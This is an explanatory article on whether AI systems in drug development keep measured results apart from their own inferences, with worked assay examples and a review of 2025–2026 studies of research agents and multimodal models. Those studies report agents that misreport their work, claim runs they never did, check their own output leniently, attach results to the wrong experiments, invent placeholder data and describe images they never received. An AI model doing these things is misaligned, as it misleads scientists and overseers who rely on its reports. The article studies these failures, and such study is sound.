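# Observed evidence and model inference in AI systems for drug development: how well models tell them apart and express uncertainty

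## What counts as an observation and what as an inference in drug development?

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into an approved medicine. It starts with choosing a biological target, usually a protein that plays a part in the disease. Chemists then design compounds that act on the target, laboratories test them in cells and animals, doctors run trials in people, and the company applies to a regulator. Drug companies estimate that a new drug costs about $2 billion and takes about a decade to develop, according to *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials and regulatory submissions* (Fick and Erman, 2026). At each stage, somebody has to decide whether to continue, based on both what people measured and what they concluded.

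AI systems now produce part of that mixture. Large language models are programs trained to continue text, and multimodal models also take in images such as micrographs and plots. They come in as early as the choice of target. Mansour and Sukkarieh (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, describe a platform that combined molecular data from patients' tissue with millions of text documents and picked out a protein called TNIK as a target for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In toxicology, universities, companies and government bodies use similar workflows to pull data out of the text, tables and images of published papers, as the workshop report *Building trust in the integration of artificial intelligence into chemical risk assessment* (2026) describes. At the far end of the process, executives from seven large drugmakers and six smaller companies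 told Fick and Erman that AI helps them find trial sites and participants and draft documents for regulators, which saves weeks. The US regulator reports, on the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page, that it handled over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, later reported a count of over 800 since 2016. (Both counts take in AI of every kind, most of it older and narrower than a language model.)

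A single system may do several of these jobs. Ock, Meda and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery*, built an agent, a language model that operates other software. It retrieves published data on a target, answers questions from the literature, proposes new molecules, predicts their properties and generates three-dimensional structures of them bound to a protein. The output of such a system mixes measured results with results that nobody has measured.

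An *observation* is a result that an experiment or trial produced, together with its method and measurement error. An *inference* goes beyond the recorded results, such as a prediction, an interpretation, or a value filled in for a missing measurement. A *synthesis statement* is an inference that combines data and literature into an interpretation that neither contains alone.

### From raw signal to prediction

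The IC50, the usual measure of how strongly a compound blocks a protein, is the concentration that halves the protein's activity, so a lower number means a more potent compound. To get one, a laboratory mixes the compound with the protein at a series of concentrations in the wells of a plate, and an instrument records a raw signal, often light, from each well. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022), which covers safety studies, defines raw data as records that result from "original observations" and are needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study's report. The rule leaves out exploratory work such as an early potency screen, but its definition is easy to apply to the plate readings.

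Nobody makes a decision from light readings. An analyst first converts each well to a percentage, using control wells that show full activity and none, then takes the median of the repeat wells at each concentration and fits an S-shaped curve through the points. The standard curve, described in the Assay Guidance Manual's *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, has four adjustable parameters. One way to write it is:

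y = bottom + (top − bottom) / (1 + (x / IC50)^h)

Here y is the percentage of activity left at concentration x, top and bottom are the two plateaus of the curve, and h sets how steeply the curve falls between them. Software adjusts the four parameters until the curve fits the points as closely as possible, then gives the processed value, which is the IC50 with a fitting error.

A reported finding is the sentence a scientist writes from an experimental result, such as "the compound inhibits the enzyme with an IC50 of 40 nM" (nM is nanomolar, a unit of concentration). It leaves out most of the method. A synthesis then joins the finding to others, perhaps from different laboratories and decades. A prediction gives a value for an experiment nobody has done. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) ranks predictive methods on a gradient below experimental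 measurement, which it calls the gold standard, and judges most property predictors inadequate for molecules of a new type.

### Why the line is one of degree

A reported finding such as an IC50 already includes some inference. In one worked example in the Assay Guidance Manual, the tested concentrations did not reach the upper plateau of the curve. Without a constraint, the software put that plateau at 128% activity, although the theoretical maximum for this kind of assay is 100%. Fixing the top at 100% cut the fitting error from about 58% to about 22% and more than doubled the IC50, even though the well readings were the same. The IC50 also depends on its definition. Some software gives the concentration at which activity is halfway between the fitted plateaus, and some gives the concentration at exactly 50% activity, but people usually call both "the IC50".

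The manual distinguishes between interpolated and extrapolated IC50 values. There should be at least one tested concentration on each side of the reported IC50, so that the number is interpolated between measurements. If the highest dose was 10 µM and the compound had barely begun to work, the laboratory should report what the experiment found, ">10 µM", even if the software calculates 34 µM, because that figure would be a guess about untested doses.

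IC50 values also vary when the same assay is repeated. The manual shows one control compound whose IC50 ranged from 4.42 to 22.63 µM over repeated runs, a fivefold spread, in an assay that it describes as stable. The spread between assays is much larger. Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, compared pairs of values from ChEMBL, a large public database of published measurements, where two assays had tested the same compound against the same target. They would expect about a twofold difference from experimental error, but in 27% of the pairs the values differed by more than tenfold. When they required the recorded assay conditions to match, the share fell to 13%, but they had to discard almost 99% of the data. An IC50 quoted without its assay is therefore a rather weak observation, which is why the method and the error belong in the definition.

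Crystal structures depend even more on models. Chemists use them to see how a compound sits in a protein, and the pictures show models, though they look like photographs. *The good, the bad and the dubious* (2013) explains that X-rays scattered by a crystal yield a map of where electrons are likely to be, averaged over at least ten trillion molecules, and that a person or program then builds an atomic model to fit the map. The person building it usually knows which compound went into the crystal and hopes to find it there.

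In *Avoiding pitfalls when modelling ligands in macromolecular crystallography*, Smart, Sharff and colleagues (2026) re-examined published structures to see how this hope can affect them. One entry in the public archive shows an inhibitor bound to part of a blood-clotting protein, but a network of about eleven water molecules fits the map there better. Another shows cholesterol in a fatty acid-binding protein. To make it fit, the depositors had set the occupancy of three atoms in the middle of cholesterol's rigid ring system to zero, in effect declaring them absent. When Smart and colleagues restored the atoms and gave the molecule a sensible shape, the correlation between model and map was 0.68, where anything well below 0.8 indicates a poor fit. They found that a fatty acid carried over from the cells that made the protein fitted well, and they call the case one of extreme confirmation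 bias.

Smart and colleagues also include a structure that passes the same test, in which the claimed compound matched the map with a correlation of 0.95. When they tried a close relative lacking one chlorine atom and one methyl group, the map showed unexplained density exactly where those two groups should be. So a crystal structure is a model, but the data can still contradict it. They advise crystallographers to check for this by building a rival model containing only water, buffer and other incidental molecules.

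Philosophers of science have mostly stopped looking for theory-free observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) quotes Elisabeth Lloyd that there is "no pristine separation of model and data". It also describes Alisa Bokulich's seven ways in which data can involve models. The mildest is conversion, which even a mercury thermometer requires, since the reader converts the height of the column to a temperature. Correction subtracts known background noise, and interpolation fills gaps in a patchy record. The most extreme is synthetic data, which come from a simulation and involve no physical contact with the thing under study.

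On this view, models in the data are often harmless and frequently useful, but they cause problems when their assumptions guarantee the answer. The encyclopedia's example of a harmless case is Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan assumed that charge comes in fixed units, but the experiment could have shown that it does not.

### A workable test

Asking whether a claim in a drug-development document refers to a specific experiment that somebody ran and could run again can help readers tell observations from inferences.

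A predicted potency is not an observation, because nobody has put the compound and the protein together. An observation also needs enough detail (which compound, which protein, which assay) that a repeat could contradict the claim. Running a prediction program twice does not count as a repeat, even if it returns the same number every time, because the compound is still not tested.

The question also settles most of the difficult cases above. An IC50 within the tested range counts as an observation, though it involves some modelling. An IC50 extrapolated beyond that range is an inference because the experiment did not reach that far. A value filled into a gap in a table is also an inference. *Evidence-based AI* (Luechtefeld and Hartung, 2026) proposes the same distinction for AI systems that extract data from studies, which should mark a missing value "not reported", never supply it, and label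 whatever they infer as inference. A crystal structure counts as an observation, but it should be reported with its fit statistics because it depends so much on the fit.

Whether a claim is an observation or an inference determines how someone who doubts it should check it. They should check an observation by looking up the record or repeating the work, and an inference by examining the reasoning or doing the experiment. The distinction doesn't determine whether the claim is true. The inhibitor that turned out to be water came from a real experiment, and many predictions are right.

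### An invented example

The compound, the enzyme and all the numbers in this example are invented. Compound 17 is a candidate cancer drug. It blocks kinase K, one of a family of enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Some tumours carry a mutant form of K that resists existing drugs. A language model with access to a company's assay records, a property-prediction program and the published literature writes this summary:

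> Compound 17 inhibits kinase K with an IC50 of 40 nM. It inhibits the drug-resistant mutant with an IC50 of 90 nM. It carries a risk of heart-rhythm disturbance. Its potency against both forms makes it worth advancing.

| Statement | What lies behind it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| IC50 of 40 nM against kinase K | Three runs in the company's laboratory, with results from 25 to 60 nM, all inside the tested range | Observation |
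| IC50 of 90 nM against the mutant | Output of the prediction program; nobody has tested the compound on the mutant | Inference |
| Risk of heart-rhythm disturbance | A paper reporting that a related compound, compound 9, blocks hERG, a channel that helps to keep the heartbeat regular | Observation about compound 9, inference about compound 17 |
| Worth advancing | The other three statements, plus a view of what is worth the money | Synthesis statement |

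The two potency sentences have the same grammar and units, so a reader can't tell from the text that only one of the values was measured in a laboratory. Retrieving data from a database can cause the same confusion, even when no prediction is involved. Landrum and Riniker point out that ChEMBL gives different variants of a protein the same target identifier, so a search for kinase K could return a measurement on the mutant, and a search for the mutant could return one on kinase K.

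The cardiac warning is harder to fault because the paper exists and the experiment took place, so a citation to it would check out. But the paper is about a different compound from the one in the warning. The warning is a good reason to run a hERG test on compound 17, but it is not yet a finding about that compound.

The recommendation depends on the 90 nM figure, since potency against the resistant form is half of the case for the drug. It can be no more certain than that prediction, however reliable the 40 nM measurement is. An honest summary would read: "Compound 17 inhibited K at 40 nM in three runs. A program predicts about 90 nM against the mutant, but this has not been tested. Compound 9, a related compound, blocked hERG. If the mutant and hERG tests come out well, compound 17 is worth advancing."

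### Three different errors

A model can go wrong with this material in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A model can invent an observation. Suppose the summary had added that compound 17 showed no toxicity in human liver cells up to 50 µM, when nobody had run a liver-cell assay. Nobody would then run one, because the work would appear to be done. If someone looked for the underlying record, they would find that the result was invented.

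It can present an inference as an observation by leaving out the word "predicted", as the summary does with the mutant. This is harder to catch because the number is in a file, where a quick check will find it, and it may even be correct.

A model can also label an inference correctly but attach the wrong confidence to it. "The program predicts, with 95% probability, an IC50 below 100 nM against the mutant" is clearly a prediction. But if such predictions hold only 60% of the time, the stated confidence is too high, and a team that trusts it may skip an assay it needs. If the stated confidence is too low, the team may drop a good compound.

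People tend to call all of this *hallucination*, but the word is more useful if it means only model output that is false or unsupported by its sources but presented as fact. This includes inventing an observation or presenting an inference as one, but not misjudging a probability in an openly labelled prediction. Definitions in the literature differ on whether plausible but ungrounded statements count. Luechtefeld and Hartung include them, whereas *Immunological Drug–Drug Interactions in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* (2026) restricts the term to factually incorrect content. Under the stricter definition, an invented liver-cell result would stop being a hallucination if compound 17 later proved harmless to liver cells. That seems wrong for drug development, because the file would still have recorded an experiment that never happened.

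### Putting numbers on confidence

Judging the confidence error takes some arithmetic, because no single prediction can show that "95%" was wrong. It takes a batch of them.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. If a well-calibrated model gives many compounds a 0.7 chance of being active, about 70% of them turn out to be active. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank true statements above false ones, regardless of the exact probabilities. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one (ties count as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

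The *Brier score* combines the two. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, write it as

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − θᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability stated for item i, θᵢ is 1 if the item proved true and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of items. Lower is better.

If six of ten compounds turn out to be active, a model that gave each a 0.9 chance of being active is off by 0.1 on the six active compounds and by 0.9 on the other four. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81 respectively. They add up to 3.3 across all ten compounds, and the score is their mean, 0.33. A prediction of 0.6 for every compound would have scored 0.24. A constant prediction of 0.5 always scores 0.25, because the error is 0.5 whether or not a compound is active. This makes 0.25 a useful benchmark, since a model with a higher score did worse than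 if it had predicted 0.5 for every compound.

| Stated probabilities for the ten compounds | Brier score | AUROC | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 0.33 | 0.5 | No, far too high |
| 0.6 for all | 0.24 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 for all | 0.25 | 0.5 | Slightly low |
| 0.3 for the six actives, 0.1 for the four inactives | 0.30 | 1.0 | No, far too low |
| 0.8 for five compounds (four active), 0.4 for the other five (two active) | 0.20 | 0.71 | Yes |

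The model that gave every compound a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. The model that gave probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 ranked all ten compounds correctly but still scored worse than the first model, because its probabilities were much too low. Igoe and colleagues make the general point that a forecast has to get both the ranking and the size of its probabilities right, and that it can get one right without the other.

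Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the decision. A chemist with the budget to test three compounds out of ten needs only the ranking, and could work with the 0.3s and 0.1s. Deciding whether compound 17 can go forward without an assay on the mutant requires knowing how likely that particular prediction is to be right, which a good ranking doesn't provide.

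## Do language models keep measured results apart from their own conclusions?

Most of the evidence comes from AI agents that carry out a whole study and write it up. Their reports mix results, claims from the literature and conclusions, much as a drug-development summary does, and researchers can check each kind of statement separately. The agents tend to report measured numbers correctly more often than they interpret them correctly. Many also misstate which experiment a number came from or how much work they did, though the best models of late 2026 do this much less than the others tested alongside them.

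### An expert check of 102 statements

Kosmos, a system made by Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question from a scientist. It runs many copies of two agents for up to 12 hours. One agent analyses data and the other searches the literature. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a piece of code. In the paper *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) sorted 102 statements from three of these reports into those that came from data analysis, those that came from the literature, and synthesis statements that interpreted the two together.

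The scientists who judged the statements could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They checked data-analysis statements by redoing the analysis, and literature statements by looking for support in published papers. For synthesis statements, they read a summary of the underlying results and judged whether the conclusion was reasonable.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
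|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The counts follow from the published percentages. The smallest groups that could give those three percentages are 55, 28 and 19, which add up to the total of 102, so no other split is possible. The intervals use Wilson's formula for proportions. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could be anywhere from just over one in three to just over three in four.

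Even so, the gap between synthesis and data analysis is probably real. If both types were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the statements as independent, but statements from one report share data and mistakes, so the real uncertainty is larger. Synthesis statements made up 19% of the sample and 38% of the refuted statements.

The evaluators also judged these statements by an easier standard in one respect. They had to assume that the summary of results was correct, so a sensible reading of a faulty analysis counted as supported. Some of the 11 supported statements may therefore be false.

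One refuted statement concerned fats in the brains of mice. Some mice had cooled down after brain stimulation, while others had received the same stimulation but stayed warm. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. Untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos called the shift "modest yet coherent" and concluded that the brain remodels its membranes to adapt to cold. The evaluator did not dispute the percentages, but replied that the change might be too small to affect how membranes work and that the intermediate value in untreated mice counted against the idea.

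Elsewhere in the same project, Kosmos similarly went too far by ruling out the possibility that the mice were making more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, from scratch. The dataset recorded metabolite levels at only one point in time, and Mitchener and colleagues point out that only measurements over time could settle the question. They attribute the low synthesis score to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

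Kosmos also made mistakes in the observations. It reported a strong negative correlation between a lipid measure and a metabolite, but the evaluator found only a weak, non-significant one. Kosmos seemed to have mixed up the values for some of the mice. It had properly presented the correlation as a result, so better wording would not have fixed the error.

Edison ran this evaluation of its own product. Its researchers chose the three reports, which they describe as representative, and extracted and sorted the statements. When an evaluator answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it or supplied more information and asked for a definite answer. Ordinary readers would not get that help. These choices are more likely to have raised the scores than lowered them, so the poor result for synthesis is easier to trust than the good result for data analysis.

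### Real numbers in the wrong place

The Kosmos evaluators could identify wrong statements, but their verdicts do not show how the errors got into the report. Tracing an error requires reading an agent's working files. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this possible in *Into the Unknown* by publishing the complete files of nine agents.

Each agent attempted 15 open research problems, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories. For each problem, the agent received a published paper with its code and data and a direction for follow-up work, then had to run the computations and write a new paper. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared each new paper with the files behind it. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check by breaking at least one of its rules. Ninety papers did not match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 included claims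 of work that the agent had not done.

A model can make such claims without planning to deceive. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs were complete, but had it use the launch script's list of runs instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

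*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the unsupported numbers it checked were results the agents had recorded for something else, although people often describe failures like these as fabrication. The study sampled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and searched the agents' files for the source of each. Excluding 45 that were settings or extraction errors left 211 reported results, of which 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the files as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. The other six appeared nowhere in the files, though an agent might have calculated some of them without saving them.

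The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were likely to be traceable, so 53 of 211 understates how common the problem was. After correcting for the sampling, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong claim.

In one paper, the agent reported an accuracy score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score belonged to the existing method it was trying to improve on. Another paper reported an error of 0.045 that was actually a standard deviation from a different run. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only match in the files was a log entry showing that a step took 1.57 seconds.

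A search of the records should find nothing for an invented number, but it will find a misattributed one, because that number is a real observation of something else. The search then seems to confirm the claim. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried checking numbers only by looking for each value in the files, they accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones. In the hypothetical example of compound 17, a model might give compound 9's IC50 as compound 17's, and a reviewer who searched the company's database for the figure would find it.

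A better check has to compare a number's meaning in the paper with its meaning in the file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files. It also tries slightly different values to see whether they would match just as well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all reported results, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a number that fails the check is not necessarily wrong.

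Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same job, recognised nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. This suggests that a model reviewing a report may miss many of the errors that another model made when writing it.

The 81% covers only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, so it doesn't show that agents rarely invent anything. The program skips whole numbers, which agents often use to describe how much work they did. A paper can therefore include an invented observation even if every decimal in it is genuine. According to the judge's notes, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine, so the tenth was invented.

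A correctly labeled measurement can also mislead if the model doesn't make clear that it was the best of several runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or left it out. After the evaluators removed selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. The equivalent for compound 17 would be to report an IC50 of 25 nM without saying that it was the best of three runs that ranged up to 60 nM. The 25 nM is a real measurement, but it is a poor estimate of the compound's potency.

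### Results that agents gathered and did not use

Even a report that matches its files can be misleading if the agent disregarded some of its results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks covered eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one, the agent requested spectra to work out the structure of an unknown compound. In another, it identified the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents in a simulated laboratory and noting the colours and precipitates that formed.

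The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the reasoning steps in 626 records of agents at work, with labels such as hypothesis, test, evidence and judgement. Claude then linked two steps wherever the text showed that one depended on the other, and evidence with no link to a later step counted as unused. On this measure, 68% of the records contained unused evidence and 53% contained a hypothesis that the agent never tested. In 26% of the records, the agent revised a hypothesis after evidence contradicted it.

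Ríos-García and colleagues summarise the first figure as evidence being ignored in 68% of the records, which sounds worse than what they measured. A single unused result is enough for a record to count, so an agent that collects more results has more chances to leave one unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and made the most tool calls, yet 81% of its records contained unused evidence, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. The labelling instructions also excluded any uncertain link, so an agent that considered a result without writing that it had would appear to have ignored it. Three human experts checked the labels on 25 records and agreed with 95.7% of them, but they relied on the same written text.

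The 26% has a similar weakness, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. A better measure is how often evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor considered an alternative, which happened in 23% of the records for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures cover only whether an agent changed its mind, not whether it adjusted its confidence by the right amount. Even by this measure, the rates for two of the three models are far too high for an agent working unsupervised on whether a compound is toxic.

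### Explanations that the data contradict

An agent may even defend a conclusion that its own results rule out. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) had agents tell muons from electrons in a simulated particle detector, using the arrival times of the light the particles produce in ice. Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the task 20 times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro four times each. In four of the Claude runs and three of the eight Gemini runs, the agent reached a result that held up under the conditions it had tested, but explained it with physics that its own data contradicted.

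In three of the Claude runs, the agents made the same mistake. They calculated the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. At a distance of 10 metres, the average was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so they concluded that light from electrons arrives in a sharper initial burst. But when Eulig measured the light that arrived in the first nanosecond, the figure was higher for muons (0.37) than for electrons (0.17). The agents' averages differed because electrons produced about eight times as much light, and a few late arrivals stretched out each event, so that most of the light fell into its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the amounts of light were similar, both averages were 0.51.

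The 0.92 and 0.69 were correct observations, so a reader who checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong. The same mistake can easily happen in drug development. Suppose compound 17 kills tumour cells, and a model writes that it works by blocking kinase K. If the same file shows that the compound kills cells that lack kinase K just as well, the explanation is wrong, though the cell-killing result is sound. The team might then spend months improving the compound's potency against a protein that plays no part in its effect.

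A model can check one claim against the data and then make another that conflicts with its own results. Eulig gave five of the Claude runs a background note containing a false claim about electrons, and all five rejected it after looking at the data. One of them then defended its choice of measurement by claiming that the muon light was spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own figure at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds.

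Eulig suggests using the explanation to predict the result in a condition that the agent did not use to support it, then checking the prediction against data. For compound 17, the prediction would be that cells without kinase K survive. This check caught four of the seven bad explanations, and recalculating a measurement already known to work caught the other three. But Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is weak evidence that they would work on new cases. Eulig was also the only person who classified the runs, and 28 runs of one simulation are enough to show that the error happens, but not how often.

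### Do newer models and better scaffolds fix this?

These problems may be temporary. Most of the models in the last two studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and developers keep improving both the models and the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps.

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the coding agent Claude Code, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of them, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of experiments it had run. This is the source of the figure of about 80% fabricated or invalid results (with ten tasks, the 95% interval is 49% to 94%). In the logs, the agent often responded to crashed code or a missing software component by generating plausible results and carrying on, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate anything.

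That was in May 2025. In the October 2026 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the judge found that only two of 135 papers presented results typed into the code as if they had been computed. Making up a whole set of results seems to have gone from normal to rare, though the two benchmarks used different tasks and judges, so they don't measure a trend precisely.

The subtler errors have also declined, but only in some models. The table combines the judge's findings with the share of numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could trace to a source.

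| Agent (2026) | Papers passing the integrity check, of 15 | Papers claiming work not done, of 15 | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence, of 15 | Numbers traced by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 3 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 8% |
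| Kimi K3 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 17% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 9 | 13 | 9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and might have favoured its own papers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six, but both judges found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's models. The tracing program, which involves no language model, also put those two models well ahead, although it covered only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers. The ranking therefore looks sound, but the pass rates depend heavily on the judge.

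The judge rated Opus 5.5's papers highly, but the program could trace only 14% of their numbers, about the same share as for the much weaker models. The judge applied only two or three tests of traceability to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly while many of its other numbers remain hard to trace, but they would need a larger labelled sample to be sure. If they are right, a reviewer who spot-checks only the main results could trust the rest too much.

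Even GPT-6 Astra failed the integrity check on four of its 15 papers, and none of the 135 papers met every condition the scientists set. A paper that describes its work honestly may still not support its conclusion.

The case for better scaffolds is weaker. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two scaffolds and found that the choice between them accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt, but on the harder chemistry tasks this did not help until the agents had nearly the whole solution. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, most of the papers failed even though the scaffold could send an agent back to review its own work up to five times and the task instructions required every number to trace to a log.

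Eulig's results were mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to work in five steps, one of which was to challenge its own conclusions, bad explanations fell from three of five runs to none of five. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one run each under the same instructions, and both gave a bad explanation. In the open-ended version of the task, Flash had avoided this error, while Pro had given an unsupported explanation for a result that did not hold up. The samples are tiny, but these results are a reason to retest a scaffold whenever the model changes.

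These scaffolds all organise an agent's work or ask it to be careful, but none forces it to copy each number from a labelled record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues believe this requirement would remove most of the misattribution they found. The poor results are therefore evidence against general advice to the agent, but they do not show whether stricter software would do better.

### How much applies to drug development?

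Kosmos is the closest match to drug development. Six of the seven discoveries that Edison presents are biological, including one on heart scarring and one on type 2 diabetes, and the published examples of judged statements also concern biology. The study by Ríos-García and colleagues is the next closest because it includes working out a structure from spectra and planning the synthesis of a molecule, which are ordinary tasks for a medicinal chemist. However, it also covers electrical circuits and materials simulations.

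The remaining evidence comes from fields further from drug development. Eulig's study covers particle physics, and MLR-Bench covers machine learning. The 15 problems in *Into the Unknown*, which also supplied the numbers for the misattribution study, come from quantum computing, plasma physics, materials, computational chemistry and similar fields. None of them involves biology or laboratory work.

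The percentages from those fields probably don't carry over to drug development. Agents there ran their own experiments, so when a program crashed, they were missing a result and could make one up. In a drug company, people and instruments usually produce the assay results, and the model only analyses or describes them. It therefore has fewer chances to invent a laboratory result, though it can still claim to have run an analysis that it didn't.

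Misattribution is more likely to carry over to drug development. It happens when files hold many similar numbers with similar labels, and drug development routinely produces such files. One compound may have IC50 values against a normal protein and several mutants, in two assays, from repeated runs. Landrum and Riniker warn that variants of a protein share one identifier in ChEMBL, so the labels can be ambiguous before any model reads them.

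These errors would also be harder to catch in drug development. Lee and colleagues had every log and result file for each paper in one folder, and could rerun code to check a result. A drug company's evidence may be spread over instrument files, laboratory notebooks, contractors' reports and published papers, and repeating an animal study takes months. A program that could trace only a quarter of the numbers in Lee and colleagues' study would probably trace a smaller share in a company's records.

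## Do multimodal models report what an image shows or what they expect it to show?

In the evidence from 2026, multimodal models do use images, but when an image is missing or hard to read, they often describe what such an image usually shows, in the same confident wording. This suggests that reviewers should check descriptions against the images, which is harder than searching the files for a number. A blot, for example, shows the proteins in a sample as dark bands, separated by size. If a model writes that one band is darker than another, no table contains that statement, so the reviewer has to find the blot and look at it.

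### How a model can answer without looking

Most multimodal models are built on a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Developers then train the model on examples that each contain an image, a question and an answer, adjusting it to give the correct answer a higher probability. This procedure doesn't check whether the answer came from the image. If the wording of the question reveals the answer often enough, the model can do almost as well from the wording alone.

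Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how much it loses. The standard training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The best possible model that reads the image has a loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both the question and the image are known. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A | Q). The gap between them is

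H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose, to invent a case, that a training set asks of thousands of blots whether there is a band at a certain size, and the image always settles it. If half the answers are yes, ignoring the images costs one bit per question. If 95% are yes, it costs only 0.29 bits, so training gives the model much less reason to look.

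This explains how a model can answer without the image, but not why it describes an image it was not given. Ahmed and colleagues point out that ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so the loss is the same whatever the model does in those cases. They suppose that the model responds as if it had the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to collect images that show something worth asking about, so that image should show something noteworthy too. This part is a hypothesis, but it fits what happens when researchers remove the images.

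### Questions about images that nobody sent

A *mirage* is a model's description of an image or other input that it was never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Mirage*. They distinguish it from hallucination, which they define as inventing details within a real task, because in a mirage the model invents the evidence itself. A mirage is still a hallucination in the broader sense of unsupported output presented as fact. In a drug-development file, it would be an invented observation.

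The Phantom-0 test set has 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that include X-rays, tissue slides, circuit diagrams and satellite views. The models received the questions without any images and without being told that an image was missing. They included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. GPT-5 also judged the responses, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

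On average, the models described absent images in over 60% of cases. Asadi and colleagues then added a type of instruction common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, and most of the rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

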